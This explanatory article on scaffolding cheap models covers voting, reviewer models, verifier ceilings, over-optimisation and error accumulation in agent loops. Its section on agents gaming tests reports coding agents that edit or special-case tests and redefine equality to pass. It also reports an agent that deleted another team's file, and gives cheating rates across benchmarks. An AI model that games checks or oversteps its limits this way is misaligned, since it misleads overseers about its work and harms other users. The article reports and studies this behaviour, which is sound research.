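*Agentic Systems as Boosting* (Galanti, 2026), a co-author's account of the work, explains that a better selector could gain only the 2.6 points between actual and perfect selection. The remaining gap between perfect selection and a stronger model comes from correct patches that nano never produced. Of the 118 tasks that the system failed, 105 had no correct patch in the pool, so nano would have trailed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 even with a perfect selector.

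The appendix gives the cost per task, modelled from measured token use:

| Selector for the eight patches | Judging cost | Total cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | $0.00 | $0.90 | 68.4% |
| One vote per pair | $0.07 | $0.97 | 75.5% |
| Three votes per pair | $0.21 | $1.10 | 76.2% |
| Five critics, three votes per pair | $0.35 | $1.25 | 76.4% |
| Fifteen votes per pair | $0.96 | $1.85 | 75.9% |

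Judging cost seven cents and brought most of the improvement. The eight runs cost more, and they raised the total to about the cost of one run of Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, which reached the same score for a reported $1.05. Sunkaraneni and colleagues caution that the two figures come from different settings, but the figures give no evidence that using the weaker model saved money. A developer could have reached the same score with one run of the stronger model, without building a selector.

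Selection worked less well on patches from other models. On a pool of Qwen3.6-27B patches with 79.2% coverage, a Qwen judge that saw only the patches recovered 24% of the available gain. Giving the judge access to the repository, with the same patches, raised that to 40% and increased the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%. A separate critic that judged patches one at a time was almost useless, because it accepted 94% of the correct patches but rejected only 4% of the wrong ones.

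On a pool of patches from Gemma-4-31B, comparison solved 61.0% of the tasks, while taking the shortest patch solved 62.8%. This result doesn't justify adopting the shortest-patch rule, because on patches from another Qwen model the rule solved 29.4%, while a random pick solved 53.8%.

Judging can also make results worse. In CommonGen, where a model must write a sentence using a given set of concepts, the first attempt succeeded 80.5% of the time. The full committee of critics and comparators lowered this to 73.0% and used 28 times as many tokens. The comparator's preferences did not match the requirement that every concept appear. With σ below zero, more votes would only make the wrong preference win more often.

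### When voters make the same mistakes

Fifteen votes per pair did no better than three, although the bound keeps shrinking as r grows. A likely reason is that the votes' errors are correlated.

Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If they err independently, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Suppose instead that in 60% of cases something they share, such as a misleading document or a common gap in training, makes all three give the same answer, which is still right 80% of the time, and that they err independently in the other 40%. The majority is then right 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 89.6% = 83.8% of the time. The correlation between any two voters' errors is 0.6, and the gain from voting over a single voter has fallen from 9.6 points to 3.8.

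Correlations of this size are common. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B the same documents and asked them to settle 1,189 questions about whether an event had happened. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.43% of the time, compared with 82.42% for DeepSeek, the best single model.

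Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 yes-or-no verdicts from 28 models on facts, mathematical solutions, code and common misconceptions for *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They assume that each verdict depends on which side of a cut-off a hidden score falls, and they estimate the correlation ρ between those scores, so their figures are not directly comparable with Kota's. Openly available models from different families had average correlations of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Repeated verdicts from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking the majority of three such verdicts brought almost no improvement.

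In their simplest model, where all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, even an unlimited committee keeps an error rate of

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is the accuracy of one voter and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 80% and ρ = 0.6 this comes to about 14%. Independent voters would bring it to zero, and perfectly correlated ones would leave it at 20%.

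Yes-or-no verdicts are hard for voting because every wrong vote goes to the same answer. Wrong answers to an arithmetic problem can be spread over many numbers, which helps explain why one small model gained so much on GSM8K from voting over its own answers. A comparator's verdict on two patches is much closer to the yes-or-no case.

Agreement is also weaker evidence of a correct answer when voters share errors. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated exact results for nine voters who are each wrong 20% of the time. If the voters' errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If one case in ten contains a shared failure that raises each voter's error rate to 80%, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases. If the shared failure raises the error rate to 90%, 24% of unanimous verdicts are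 wrong. Unanimity was a much better sign of a correct answer in Kota's experiment, where answers that were both unanimous and highly confident covered 47% of the questions and were right 97.87% of the time.

### A second model as reviewer or as candidate

Different models share fewer errors than repeated calls to one model, so a second model should be able to help. It is often used as a reviewer, which reads the first model's answer and keeps or corrects it. Zhang and Shrestha tested this on mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning, using 48 pairs drawn from 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model in a pair took both roles, which gave 96 combinations.

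Only 9 of the 96 combinations of writer and reviewer beat the stronger model of the pair by a statistically significant margin, and in 8 of those the weaker model was the reviewer. Review looks much better when the pair is compared only with the model that wrote the answer. In mathematics, for example, review by Qwen3-8B raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B working alone scored 6.4 points more than the two together.

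The reviewers tended to follow the answers they read. When asked how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, Llama listed the primes up to 29 and answered 10. Working alone, Qwen found the correct answer, 11, but when it reviewed Llama's answer, it copied Llama's list and also answered 10. When the stronger model was right on its own and reviewed a wrong answer from the weaker one, its final answer was right only 40% of the time. The figure was 17% when the weaker model was right and reviewed a wrong answer from the stronger one. When the reviewers saw their own earlier answers instead, they kept over 90% of the right ones, so a second reading alone doesn't explain the errors.

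Letting both models answer separately and then choosing one of their answers preserves this independence. The table compares each approach with the stronger model alone, averaged over the 48 pairs. Compute is the number of parameters times the number of tokens read and written.

| Use of the second model | Relative cost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews the weaker | 2.8× | −3.0 points |
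| Weaker model reviews the stronger | 2.6× | −1.6 points |
| Trained scorer picks one of two separate answers | 1.9× | +1.2 points |
| Outside model judge picks one of two separate answers | 1.9× plus a fee | +4.1 points |

The trained scorer was significantly better than the stronger model in 19 pairs and significantly worse in none. But it gained only about 15% of the 7.6 points that perfect selection would have added, and its gain on code was too small to distinguish from chance. The outside judge, a commercial service called JEV, gained about half of those points and cost 4 to 21 cents per thousand questions.

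Debate has a risk similar to that of review, because the models see each other's answers before they decide. When Kota's three models could revise their answers after reading each other's, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of them scored alone. Kota attributes this to models switching away from correct answers when others confidently disagreed.

Zhang and Shrestha ran almost all their tests with the models' long reasoning turned off. In the two mathematics combinations where they turned it on for Qwen3-8B, review still scored about 3 points lower than the reviewer working alone. They also cite an experiment by Xiang and colleagues on stronger models, in which Anthropic's Claude reviewed code from OpenAI's Codex. The review raised the pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%, but Claude reached 91.4% when it wrote the code alone.

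## When the checker accepts wrong answers

A verifier that sometimes accepts a wrong answer puts a ceiling on repeated sampling. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and a single attempt is right with probability p. An attempt is right and passes with probability p, and it is wrong but passes with probability (1 − p)f. If it fails, the scaffold tries again. Retrying makes it more likely that something eventually passes, but it does not change the mix of right and wrong answers among those that do. However many attempts the scaffold makes, an answer that passes is right with probability

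p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a weak model is right 20% of the time and the tests pass 10% of its wrong answers, then out of 100 attempts, 20 right answers and 8 wrong ones pass. Choosing among the passing answers therefore gives at most 71% accuracy (20/28), however many times the model is called. A strong model that is right 75% of the time does better with a single call. If the tests pass only 1% of wrong answers, the limit rises to 96% and the weak model can do better. The two break even when the tests pass 8.3% of wrong answers.

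Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact success rate after N attempts, including for verifiers that reject some right answers. If the verifier accepts a share t of the right answers, an attempt passes with probability s = tp + (1 − p)f, and

success after N attempts = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that at least one attempt passes. For the weak model above, with t = 1:

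| Attempts | Perfect verifier | f = 1% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 66% | 58% |
| 10 | 89% | 87% | 69% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 96% | 71% |

The weak model overtakes the strong one at the seventh attempt when f is 1%, but never does when f is 10%. At 10%, almost all of the weak model's possible improvement comes in the first ten attempts.

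Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If tests reject half of the right answers but never pass a wrong one, the scaffold still eventually reaches 100%, though it needs about twice as many attempts. But if the tests also pass 10% of wrong answers (f = 10%), rejecting half of the right ones lowers the ceiling from 71% to 56%, because the ceiling depends on the ratio of f to t.

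The ceiling also differs from task to task. With f at 10%, it is 98% on a task the model solves 80% of the time and 17% on one it solves 2% of the time. On a task the model cannot solve, every answer that passes is wrong.

### Weak models and thin tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks whose original tests cover few cases. They used the original tests as the verifier, then judged whether programs were actually correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions with many more tests. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+, with models ranging from Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o.

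Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the extended ones if a weaker model had written them. This gives a simple condition under which no budget lets the weak model catch up:

P(strong model is right in one attempt) > P(weak model is right, given that its answer passes)

The right-hand side is the weak model's ceiling. Many of the weaker models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's score for a single attempt.

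The effect comes mostly from tasks with poor tests. One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also cut off the decimals, turning 2.5 into 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong answers that pass the checker, since a hidden bug can do more harm than a correct program does good. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost a set number of points, and finding nothing that passed earned 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they treated attempts as free.

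A simplified version of the experiment in their appendix shows why. It divides tasks into easy and hard ones, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B and tests that pass 25% of wrong answers:

| | Share of tasks | Right in one attempt | Right if the answer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 58% | 87% | 96% |
| Hard tasks | 42% | 13% | 37% |

The model solves most easy tasks on the first attempt, so a rejection suggests that the task is hard. The chance that it is hard is 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. From the third attempt on, most answers that pass are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a second attempt is worth making but a third is not. If it does twice as much harm, a single attempt is best. If it does ten times as much, it is better not to use the model at all.

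The best limit was much higher for some models, especially at low penalties, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measurements are out of date, but the condition for catching up applies to any pair of models.

### Near misses and model-written tests

Iyengar repeated the analysis on the same HumanEval and MBPP samples and added CodeContests, again with older models. The share of wrong programs that passed rose with model ability. On HumanEval, it was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o.

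This is compatible with the earlier result because the two studies divide by different totals. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85% of the time, with those two values of f. Of 100 weak programs, 10 are right and about 1.4 are wrong but pass, so 12% of the programs that pass are wrong. Of 100 strong programs, 85 are right and about 4.7 are wrong but pass, so 5% of the programs that pass are wrong. A strong model's wrong programs probably fail only on unusual inputs, while many of a weak model's fail on every input.

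A developer who changes models therefore has to measure f again. If the checker is a reward model, which is trained to score answers, the developer can also correct for the change by resetting the passing score, which tests don't allow. At a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed the larger model's wrong answers more often.

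Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what would happen with tests written by models. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 agent tasks and tested the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote verifiers that accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones.

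These averages do not show how false rejections are distributed across verifiers. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution they were given. One verifier for a banking task accepted only operations on a fixed list, which omitted a permitted query, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. If all of GPT-6 Astra's false rejections came from verifiers that reject everything, repeated sampling would return nothing on about a third of the tasks. Stroebl and colleagues had noted that a verifier might reject every correct answer, but were unsure whether this happens in practice.

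When a model tests its own code, the tests can share the code's assumptions, which can produce the opposite error. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to simulate a vibrating elastic solid and tested it only on a cube aligned with the axes. The program passed those tests but failed on a distorted shape. GLM-5.2's program for the same task also passed the model's own tests, but it failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

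Model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. In the same survey, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The table applies the ceiling formula to several measured verifiers, assuming a model that is right 20% of the time.

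| Verifier | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM (*Checking the Checkers*) | 60.8% | 2.0% | 88% |
| Written by GPT-6 Astra (Yin and colleagues) | 67.4% | 5.4% | 76% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.8 (Yin and colleagues) | 67.7% | 13.7% | 55% |
| Judge on MATH-500 (*Checking the Checkers*) | 83.8% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Random pick of eight judges on MATH-500 (Iyengar) | 93.1% | 50.7% | 31% |

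The verifier that accepts the most right answers has the lowest ceiling. The rates come from different tasks, and AceMath's wrong answers were synthetic, so the table shows how much f matters but not which verifier is best.

Calling the judges more often does not reliably help. When Iyengar replaced one judge call with a majority vote of nine on MATH-500, acceptance rose by a factor of 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for right ones. The ceiling rises only if acceptance grows by a larger factor for right answers than for wrong ones. This happened on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where success rose by up to 4.8 points.

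### Chasing the highest score

The wrong answers described so far passed the checker by luck. A wrong answer can also pass because the scaffold selects for high scores, or because an agent deliberately games the test.

In *best-of-n* selection, the scaffold makes n attempts and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose a scorer is reliable over most of its range, but a few wrong answers have some feature that earns them top marks:

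| Score | Share of attempts | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2% | 25% |
| High | 28% | 75% |
| Low | 70% | 12% |

One attempt is right 30% of the time. The best-scored of ten is right 64% of the time, mostly because ten attempts usually include one with a high score but none with the top score. Success falls to 43% with fifty attempts and 32% with a hundred. As the number of attempts grows further, success approaches 25%, which is worse than a single attempt. This is *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps improving while the answers get worse. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Gao and colleagues, in which optimising against a stand-in reward model made true performance worse.

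In Iyengar's model, by contrast, the success rate of accept-or-reject verification can level off as attempts increase but cannot fall. As n grows, best-of-n success approaches the share of right answers among those at the very top of the score range, however good the scorer is on lower-scoring answers. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from a set of judges and reward models was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges alone. On GPQA, the same scorer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

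The highest-scoring answers can be very odd. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases could pass as answers, with average false acceptance rates of 80.6% for a Llama-3-70B judge and 14.6% for GPT-4o. This can matter even when nobody is trying to fool the checker, because a larger pool of attempts is more likely to contain one that the checker overrates.

One remedy is to pick at random among all attempts with a high or top score, instead of always taking the highest. In the example above, a scaffold that does this approaches 72% as attempts increase. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes related theoretical work from 2025, in which a version of best-of-n based on rejection sampling eases the problem that more attempts may not improve the average reward.

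Another option is to use a better check on some of the answers. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study systems with a cheap score and an expensive check, such as inspection by a person. They prove that the best policy is to reject answers that score below one threshold, accept those that score above a higher one, and send the rest to the expensive check. The proof assumes that the score is calibrated, so that answers scoring 0.8, for example, are right 80% of the time.

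Over-optimisation breaks the calibration assumption at the highest scores, where the rule accepts answers most readily. The practical algorithm does not rely on calibration. It also sends a small random share of confidently accepted and rejected answers to the expensive check, and adjusts the thresholds when the result differs from the original decision.

### Agents that game the test

An agent that can read or edit the tests can exploit them on purpose. For the clock bug, it could delete the failing test or write a special case for the date the test checks. Researchers call this cheating or *reward hacking*, and many use these terms without implying that the model intends to deceive.

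In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents cheat to pass tests. They changed tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, and told agents to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong, so any pass was a cheat. On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value, it cheated 2.9% of the time.

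Models edited tests or wrote special cases for them. In more elaborate cases, they redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true, or counted how often a function had run so that it could return different outputs for the same input.

Zhong and colleagues also tested changes to the scaffold:

- On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench the effect was much smaller, from 66% to 54%.
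- Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered honest performance. Read-only tests restored that performance and prevented editing, though special cases still worked.
- Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. On ordinary tasks it raised the pass rate from 80% to 83%.
- Letting the agent stop and call for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

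Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures cheating on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating can mean tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent was asked to free space in a shared store and deleted a file that another team was using.

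| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is considerable. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Even low cheating rates add up over many attempts. At 4.1% per attempt, twenty independent attempts include at least one cheat 57% of the time. Selecting answers by tests makes this worse, because successful cheats pass. If a model solves a task honestly 20% of the time, cheats successfully 4.1% of the time, and otherwise fails the tests, 17% of the answers that pass are cheats. With the same cheating rate on a task it solves honestly 2% of the time, 67% of the answers that pass are cheats. Gray Swan's scenarios are not all coding tasks with tests, so this calculation only illustrates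 how the rates combine.

#### Does cheating rise with ability?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found no clear trend. All five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it covers attempted to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, as listed in 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026). In Gray Swan's results, some of the most capable models cheated least, and a model from Google's cheaper Flash line cheated most.

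Training explains the differences in cheating rates better than ability does. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are both leading models, yet their rates differ tenfold. AISI also concludes that training methods, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour. A cheap model's benchmark score therefore does not show whether it cheats rarely or very often.

The tests also differ from one another in ways that change the rates:

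- ImpossibleBench leaves no honest way to pass. On ordinary tasks, a more capable model has less occasion to cheat because it can more often succeed honestly.
- AISI counts attempts to cheat that a monitoring model detected, and calls its figures lower bounds. ImpossibleBench counts only cheats that worked.
- Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, counts cheating among successful runs only. On a cybersecurity benchmark, 37.1% of 22 models' passes involved cheating. Kouremetis contrasts this with a US government audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs for one such benchmark, successful or not. NIST, the agency behind that kind of audit, warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

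How often a model tries to cheat can depend more on the task than on the model's version. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the evaluation group METR, which saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1%.

#### Which designs are exposed

Separate attempts have an advantage here, because one attempt cannot copy another's cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 7% cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

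An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record still cheated, even though nearly all the cheats were marked as rejected. When Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat, presented as their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 repeated it. This suggests that an agent loop that keeps its full history can carry a cheat forward by itself. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat.

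| Design | Lucky errors | Chasing a high score | Gaming the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, no verifier | Nothing catches them | Not exposed | No test to game |
| Separate attempts, hidden tests | Exposed, up to the ceiling | Little, since any pass will do | Hard without seeing the tests |
| Separate attempts, highest score wins | Exposed | Most exposed | Hard without seeing the scorer |
| Agent loop with visible tests | Exposed at each submission | Exposed if it works towards a score | Most exposed |
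| A check at every step | Exposed at every step | Exposed if the check is a score | Depends on whether the model sees the check |

More tests help catch wrong answers that pass by luck, but they may help less against deliberate gaming. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model judge was very good at recognising clear cases of reward hacking in code, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

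### Proof checkers

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal language. For a sound checker, f is zero, so the ceiling is 100% on every task that the model can solve at all. Lucky errors and over-optimisation disappear, since a proof that passes is valid however the model found it. After a false rejection, the model only needs to try again, as long as some correct proofs pass. This is the best case for many cheap calls, which are then limited only by coverage and price.

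The remaining source of error is the statement being proved. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, so the checker correctly accepts the proof even though the program is useless. The full requirement would add that the output contains the same items as the input. Retrying or voting among valid proofs can't correct the omission, because every attempt proves the same statement. A larger search may make things worse, since the flawed statement is often easier to prove than the intended one. A strong model faces the same problem, though it may be more likely to notice the omission if asked to review the statement first.

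Ordinary tests have this weakness too. When Yin and colleagues screened existing benchmarks, they removed 45 of 267 tasks because the verifiers were defective. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) audited a test suite for rebuilding old software and found 28 defects. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The suite's reference answers sometimes came from the same program that the auditors used to check the tests, so the two agreed perfectly even where both were wrong.

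Comparing many attempts can help find such errors. The same audit recommends investigating the test whenever several separately written programs agree with one another but not with the reference answer. The programs may still share a mistake, particularly if one model wrote them all, so a person has to decide whether the programs or the reference answer is wrong.

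## How errors accumulate over many steps

The formulas so far give each attempt a single chance of success. In an agent loop, that chance depends on every step along the way. Suppose fixing the clock bug takes n steps in a row, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the patch. The attempt then succeeds with probability

success after n steps = p^n

The *horizon* is the number of steps at which this falls to a chosen success rate s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives

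horizon = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. Getting 99.9% right raises this 50% horizon to about 693 steps. When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially.

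The table compares a weak model that gets 99% of steps right with a strong one that gets 99.9% right. The last column assumes that the weak model's runs are independent and that a perfect verifier checks the finished work.

| Steps in the task | Weak model, one run | Strong model, one run | Weak runs needed to match one strong run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 2 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 6 |
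| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 142 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | about 10,600 |

A difference of less than one percentage point in success rate per step grows to 60 points over 500 steps. If each step costs eighty times as much with the strong model, rerunning the weak model until it succeeds is cheaper for tasks of up to about 430 steps. On longer tasks it is more expensive despite the lower price per token, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

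All of this assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery from mistakes. Real agents depart from each assumption, and not always in ways that hurt the weak model.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that they could measure execution alone. They gave the model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any working.

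All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, a model with a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake would be about 95.5% accurate per turn. Larger models completed many more turns before making a mistake than smaller ones with nearly the same first-step accuracy, so a single-step test can miss the difference that matters most on a long job.

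Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall was not just old errors carried forward. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong.

When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which suggests that the length of the text itself lowers accuracy somewhat. This drop was smaller for larger models, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. Planting errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*, and larger models were no less prone to it. A likely reason for the effect is that language models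 learn to continue a text plausibly, and another mistake is a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes.

Self-conditioning means that errors are not independent, but it cannot shorten a horizon that ends at the first mistake, because the history contains no errors until then. It does harm afterwards, when an agent needs to recover. Sinha and colleagues looked for similar patterns in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that agents repeated or built on their own mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. These figures are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in such tasks is wrong.

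Prompting models to write out their working before each answer did not prevent self-conditioning, since accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Only the Qwen3 thinking models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and the scaffold dropped the reasoning from previous turns. Training that rewards success rather than likely continuations may also have helped. A developer who turns off a cheap model's reasoning to save money could therefore bring the problem back.

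Asking models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well than showing them only the most recent turns. Rechecking helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks filled up the context window and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making arithmetic errors. Showing only the most recent turns suits only tasks where the current state contains everything needed for the next step. MAKER, a system that splits a task into single steps and votes on each, relies on tasks of this kind.

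#### Voting against size

The same experiment directly compares many calls with a bigger model. Sinha and colleagues suggest that large models may be more reliable because they contain redundant internal circuits whose errors average out. They tried to imitate this with Gemma3-12B by sampling several answers at every turn and keeping the most common. They took enough samples to match the number of tokens the model would have used to write out its working.

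Voting improved the results only slightly. It did far worse than having the same model write out its reasoning, and worse than a larger model answering directly. This is preliminary evidence from one model on an artificial task, but here the same budget helped much more when used serially than in parallel.

Serial reasoning also separated the leading models of 2025. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a whole list of words in one turn and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly, managed no more than six words. With reasoning, the results were:

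| Model | Steps in one turn, 80% success | Error rate per step, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.186% |

The values in the last column come from the horizon formula. GPT-5 lasted five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet by making about four fewer errors per ten thousand steps. Newer models have replaced all four models, but the formula shows why such small differences in error rate are hard to see in short tests.

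### Half-lives and time horizons

Real tasks rarely divide into equal, countable steps. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. It runs an agent on tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long the agent can run, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR uses only tasks that don't split easily into independent parts, and it counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

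Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the p^n formula also applies when task length is measured in the minutes a human would need instead of in steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Forethought's web version of the essay offers the explanation that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt.

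In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which can be written as

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

where t is the length of the task and T is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the chance of failing per minute is constant, as in Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the chance falls as the task goes on. The estimates were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had longer horizons, but k had hardly changed.

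| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, the half-life model predicts 99% success on tasks of up to nine minutes, while the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts it only on tasks of up to about half a minute. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizons are about twenty times as long as the Weibull curve's. Ord concludes that nobody knows these horizons with any confidence, although much useful work needs 99% reliability.

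#### Does an agent get safer as it goes?

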